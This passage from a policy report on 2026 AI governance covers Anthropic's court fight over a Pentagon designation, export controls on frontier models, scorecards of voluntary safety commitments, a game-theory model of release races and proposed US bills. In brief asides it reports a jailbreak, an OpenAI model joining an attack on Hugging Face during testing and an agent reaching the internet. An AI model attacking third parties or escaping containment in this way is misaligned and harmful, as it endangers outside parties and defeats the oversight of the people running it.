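On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation in a 2–1 vote. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might fail during an operation. At the hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, said at that hearing that she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic.

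The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the use of Claude in work for the department (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the broader boycott by contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

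The Pentagon did not get what it originally wanted, because Anthropic kept both limits, even though it told the court that reinstating all the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. This is one of the clearest cases of a developer keeping to its values at a high and visible cost. But the military could use suppliers that had accepted its terms, so Anthropic's refusal mainly limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude.

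### Speed without published rules

Government orders took effect much faster than any of the laws written for AI. The Commerce Department removed two models from the world market in one evening, while the Italian privacy regulator could remove ChatGPT only from Italy. But the Italian regulator had explained what it objected to and what OpenAI had to do about it.

| Official action | Reasons | Conditions for ending it | Way to challenge it |
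|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order on ChatGPT, 2023 | Alleged violations, listed in public | Published within two weeks | The courts |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No details in the letter; verbal evidence of a jailbreak | None published | No known appeal process; limited access to the courts |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source | None published | None, because there was no formal decision |
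| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | A four-page memo, which Anthropic saw only after suing | None published, though Hegseth had demanded "all lawful uses" | An appeal to the department within 30 days, and the courts |

Anthropic would have had difficulty challenging the June order in court. US export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies, so the company would probably have had to argue that the order violated the Constitution. Negotiation took less than three weeks, while Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, which began in March, were still unresolved in November.

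Without published criteria, other developers could learn little from either case. Anthropic's tests suggested that GPT-5.5 could do everything described in Amazon's report, yet the government left that model on sale. A company preparing a launch could not tell whether officials cared most about the model's underlying ability, the jailbreak or the developer. Roytburg and Nolan report critics' concern that such a system lets officials favour some companies over others. They quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that such ad hoc decisions were bad for business and national security.

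Some secrecy is justified because a detailed public account of a jailbreak would help attackers. The executive order also classifies the government's tests of hacking ability, though it lets officials share their assessments with developers.

The government could still have published what level of danger would lead it to act, who would decide, and how a company could respond. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted something like this. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute, and OpenAI asked for a repeatable process.

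These measures also had limited reach. The Commerce Department could stop Anthropic from serving a customer in Paris, but its order did not stop that customer from using Kimi K2.7, which could find the same flaws. The review of GPT-5.6 did not address dangers inside the developer, because checking who may buy a model does not contain it in a laboratory. In July, the month of its general release, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests.

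The executive order's 60-day deadline for a regular process fell on 1 August, but the following week officials still had not told companies how long a review would take.

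## How well companies keep voluntary promises, and what follows

Individual cases cannot show how often developers keep their promises, so some researchers have scored many companies against a single list of commitments. The 2023 White House commitments suit this method well because 16 companies eventually made the same eight promises.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording, such as whether a company had brought in outsiders to try to make its models misbehave. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company and agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers. The whole team then settled the disagreements. They counted only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024,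 not leaks or press reports.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined that September averaged 45%.

Scores for the individual commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
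|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half of the companies made no such models and got full marks automatically |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, and none got full marks |

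The figure for information sharing is the average across that commitment's four questions. Without the automatic marks in the first row, the overall average would be about 50%.

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company with good security may prefer not to describe it. The 17% for protecting weights is therefore probably too low. The 34% for rewards is more reliable, because a reward that nobody knows about attracts few reports. The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

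The study also cannot show whether a company did something because it had promised to. All 16 companies kept their promise to describe what their models could do, but those descriptions are also useful advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every danger on the White House's list. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and came with no system for checking them. They recommend that companies publish a report on what they did to keep a promise, perhaps six months after making it.

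None of the 30 questions covers whether a bad test result ever delayed a launch, so a company could score 100% without holding back a model.

### The Seoul promise

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier to check because it had a deadline and required a document. Wildeford wrote from Paris, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had published frameworks, and that Google DeepMind had updated its own. The Seoul promise very probably influenced the timing, since so many companies are unlikely to have finished the same kind of document at once without it.

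Not every company kept the promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, seven of which had signed in Seoul. More than a year after the deadline, it still recommended that two of the seven publish a full framework: the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

### Grades for safety practice

The index, published in July 2026, is the newest broad comparison of developers' safety practices. Seven experts graded the nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Their evidence came from public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic ranked first with 2.66 points (C+), ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

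| Area | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 |
| Current harms | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 |

The companies did best at sharing information, which is a small burden compared with delaying a product. They did worst at existential safety, which concerns AI that could escape human control or cause a global catastrophe.

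The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, in some cases because competitors might not pause too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

These grades depend more on opinion than the White House scores do. Each reviewer decided how to weight each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. The institute is also a campaigning organisation, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The reviewers saw evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so their grades don't reflect the break-ins of that summer or the pauses that followed.

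The two scorecards also measure different things, so a company that keeps a weak promise does well on the White House questions but may still get a poor grade for safety. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the top three places in both.

### Why rely on developers?

Developers know more about their models than any official does, and they often know it months before outsiders can use the models. They can also act faster than legislators, as OpenAI did when one of its agents reached the internet in September. They invented many of the practices that officials now require. For example, Anthropic published the first safety framework two years before California passed a law requiring such documents.

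Wildeford considers it normal for regulation to develop from voluntary practice. Airlines adopted safety standards voluntarily through industry associations, and US regulators later built on them. A law written too early can do harm, and he gives the example of US environmental reviews, which sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. A voluntary trial lets officials find out whether a practice works before they make it compulsory.

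Voluntary practices can also gain some legal force without a new law. If someone sues a company for negligence, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and to decide this it often looks at what similar companies do. Once most developers test their models for dangerous abilities, a developer that skips the tests is easier to sue.

Wildeford doubts that this gradual process can keep up with AI. Aviation had decades to develop its standards. Other industries could also learn from disasters. For example, a 1911 dam collapse in Pennsylvania killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law, but a large enough AI disaster might leave no survivors to pass new laws.

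A more immediate problem is that the people who judge whether a model is safe enough also want to sell it. Writing about Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests that this conflict of interest matters even if Amodei is sincere.

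Competitors can also take advantage of a cautious company, as Google learned with LaMDA. Investors, however, are not always impatient. Shares in Anthropic, by then a public company, rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced a six-week training delay, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This is weak evidence because it covers only one morning's trading and the delay was short.

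Finally, voluntary restraint doesn't constrain companies that choose not to adopt it. The Next Web reports that a Google DeepMind employee, when asked whether OpenAI's August pause had made government action less necessary, said no, because only the leading companies were in a position to slow down. The employee then asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

### Two companies and a penalty

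Competition can keep companies from acting on good intentions. In this example, Larkfield, the fictional developer, has a competitor, Osmond. Each has a finished model and can either wait for better safeguards or release early. The table gives the value of each outcome to the two companies in hundreds of millions of dollars, including sales, reputation and their share of any harm.

| | Osmond waits | Osmond releases early |
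|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield waits** | Larkfield 4, Osmond 4 | Larkfield 0, Osmond 3 |
| **Larkfield releases early** | Larkfield 3, Osmond 0 | Larkfield 2, Osmond 2 |

Both companies do best if both wait. But if Larkfield expects Osmond to release early, Larkfield gets 2 by also releasing early and nothing by waiting. Osmond faces the same choice, so the two can end up racing even though both would prefer caution. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

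Suppose Larkfield thinks Osmond will wait with probability *p*. Waiting is worth 4*p* to Larkfield on average, and early release is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Waiting is better only if *p* is greater than 2/3, so Larkfield still releases early if it is 60% sure that Osmond will wait.

Wildeford describes the real situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by releasing early, whatever its competitor does. Changing both 3s in the table to 5s produces a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, proof that the other company is waiting may be enough to make each company wait, and outside evaluators working in both companies could provide that proof. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company with the same proof would still have a reason to release early, because it could take the whole market.

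Developers' public statements fit the assurance game better. Altman and Musk, for example, quickly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. But a company that intended to release early would also have reason to encourage its competitors to wait.

A penalty makes early release less attractive. If the penalty is *f*, Larkfield waits when *p* is greater than (2 − *f*)/3:

- California's maximum of $1 million per violation (*f* = 0.01) lowers the confidence Larkfield needs from 66.7% to 66.3%, assuming that an early release would break the law at all.
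- A penalty of $100 million (*f* = 1) lowers it to 33.3%.
- With a penalty above $200 million, waiting is better whatever Osmond does. If the law covers both companies, both wait and neither pays.

These figures are calculated as if a company that breaks the law always pays. A European fine of $600 million looks like more than enough to stop Larkfield if payment is certain, but may not stop it if Larkfield thinks it has less than one chance in three of having to pay, because the expected cost is then below $200 million.

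Now suppose the $300 million penalty is certain, but the law does not cover Osmond. Larkfield waits. Osmond can predict this and waits too, because it gets 4 by waiting and 3 by releasing alone. A law can therefore influence a company it does not cover, provided the company also prefers mutual caution.

If Osmond cares less about the danger and would get 5 by releasing alone, it releases early. The law still requires Larkfield to wait, so Larkfield gets nothing. Without the law, it would have released too and got 2. The law keeps Larkfield's dangerous model off the market but leaves that market to Osmond, the less careful company.

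### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei agrees that one careless company is enough to put the public at risk. In his November essay he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants the law to include:

- a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
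- compulsory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, with government power to block training, internal use or release through a well-defined procedure;
- outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees;
- a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones;
- limits on how fast AI advances across the industry.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of the Axios column, reports that OpenAI's leaders want developers to prove that their safety measures work before they build more capable systems.

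David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Some evidence supports this. Limiting the whole industry's speed would help preserve the leader's advantage, and Anthropic has the highest-ranked public model. The company's earlier proposal also suited it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that in October Politico obtained a confidential Anthropic draft that would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Few models would meet that test before it was too late. Amodei's November essay uses a broader test, "unacceptable risk to the public".

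Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stronger safety laws in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company looking for protection would normally ask for the opposite. Anthropic might still benefit from the plan, which doesn't make the rules bad but is a good reason for someone else to set the thresholds.

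Anthropic's own 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei suggested for everyone. This could be hypocrisy, but a company in an assurance game would also behave this way, accepting a short delay on its own and a longer one only if its competitors had to wait too.

Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of official approval. Product liability lets people harmed by a product sue its maker, which gives the company a reason to be careful and spares officials from having to predict every danger. However, it leaves every decision before the harm to the developer, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough. Europe will soon provide some evidence,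 because its new strict liability rules start on 9 December.

### Brundage's criticism

Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, questions the sincerity of companies that fought state AI laws and now ask for rules. "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails," he wrote in the *Guardian*, as The Next Web reports.

In the two-company example, a developer that really preferred mutual caution would welcome a large enough penalty that applied to everyone. Lobbying against such rules is therefore some evidence that a company values early release more than it admits, though not conclusive evidence, because a company can support regulation and still object to a badly written bill. The Future of Life Institute similarly found that reassuring statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their commercial conduct or their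 positions on legislation. The criticism about legislation applies less to Anthropic, since Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to override state laws.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward as of 4 December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

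They differ in how much they would take out of a developer's hands:

| Decision | Amodei's outline | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Agencies or organisations they license | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Who decides on release | The company, unless the government blocks it | The company, if the model meets government standards and the government does not block it | The government, which must approve each advanced model | The company, unless the government blocks it |
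| Who controls the pace of development | The company, within legal limits | The company, within limits the government may set | The company | The company |

The FRONTIER Act would leave developers the most discretion, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It resembles California's SB 53 in this respect but adds outside testing and a power to block models. Its original July version was also meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version would have placed heavier duties on larger developers, which partly answers the worry that regulation keeps small competitors out.

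The MONITOR Act would take the release decision itself away from developers. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 supports the comparison. Under a statute, developers could at least know in advance what they had to show.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of development. Government evaluators would test models before a company's own staff used them, as well as before release. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could limit how fast a company's models improve or how much it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so a victim such as Hugging Face would have a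 clearer claim. The draft combines the liability Sacks prefers with the controls Amodei wants.

Its main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given how quickly AI is advancing.

Another problem with all of these plans is that some developers are beyond the reach of the law. The United States can regulate models sold to Americans, but it cannot recall weights that a foreign developer has published. Amodei wants to slow such developers down through strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a block on Chinese use of data centres abroad, better protection of model weights, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. These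 measures could lengthen the American lead, so that American companies would lose less by waiting, but they would not make foreign developers more careful.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate. So far only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Maloy.

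A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The September accord created no new legal requirements, so a developer may risk little by missing the deadline.
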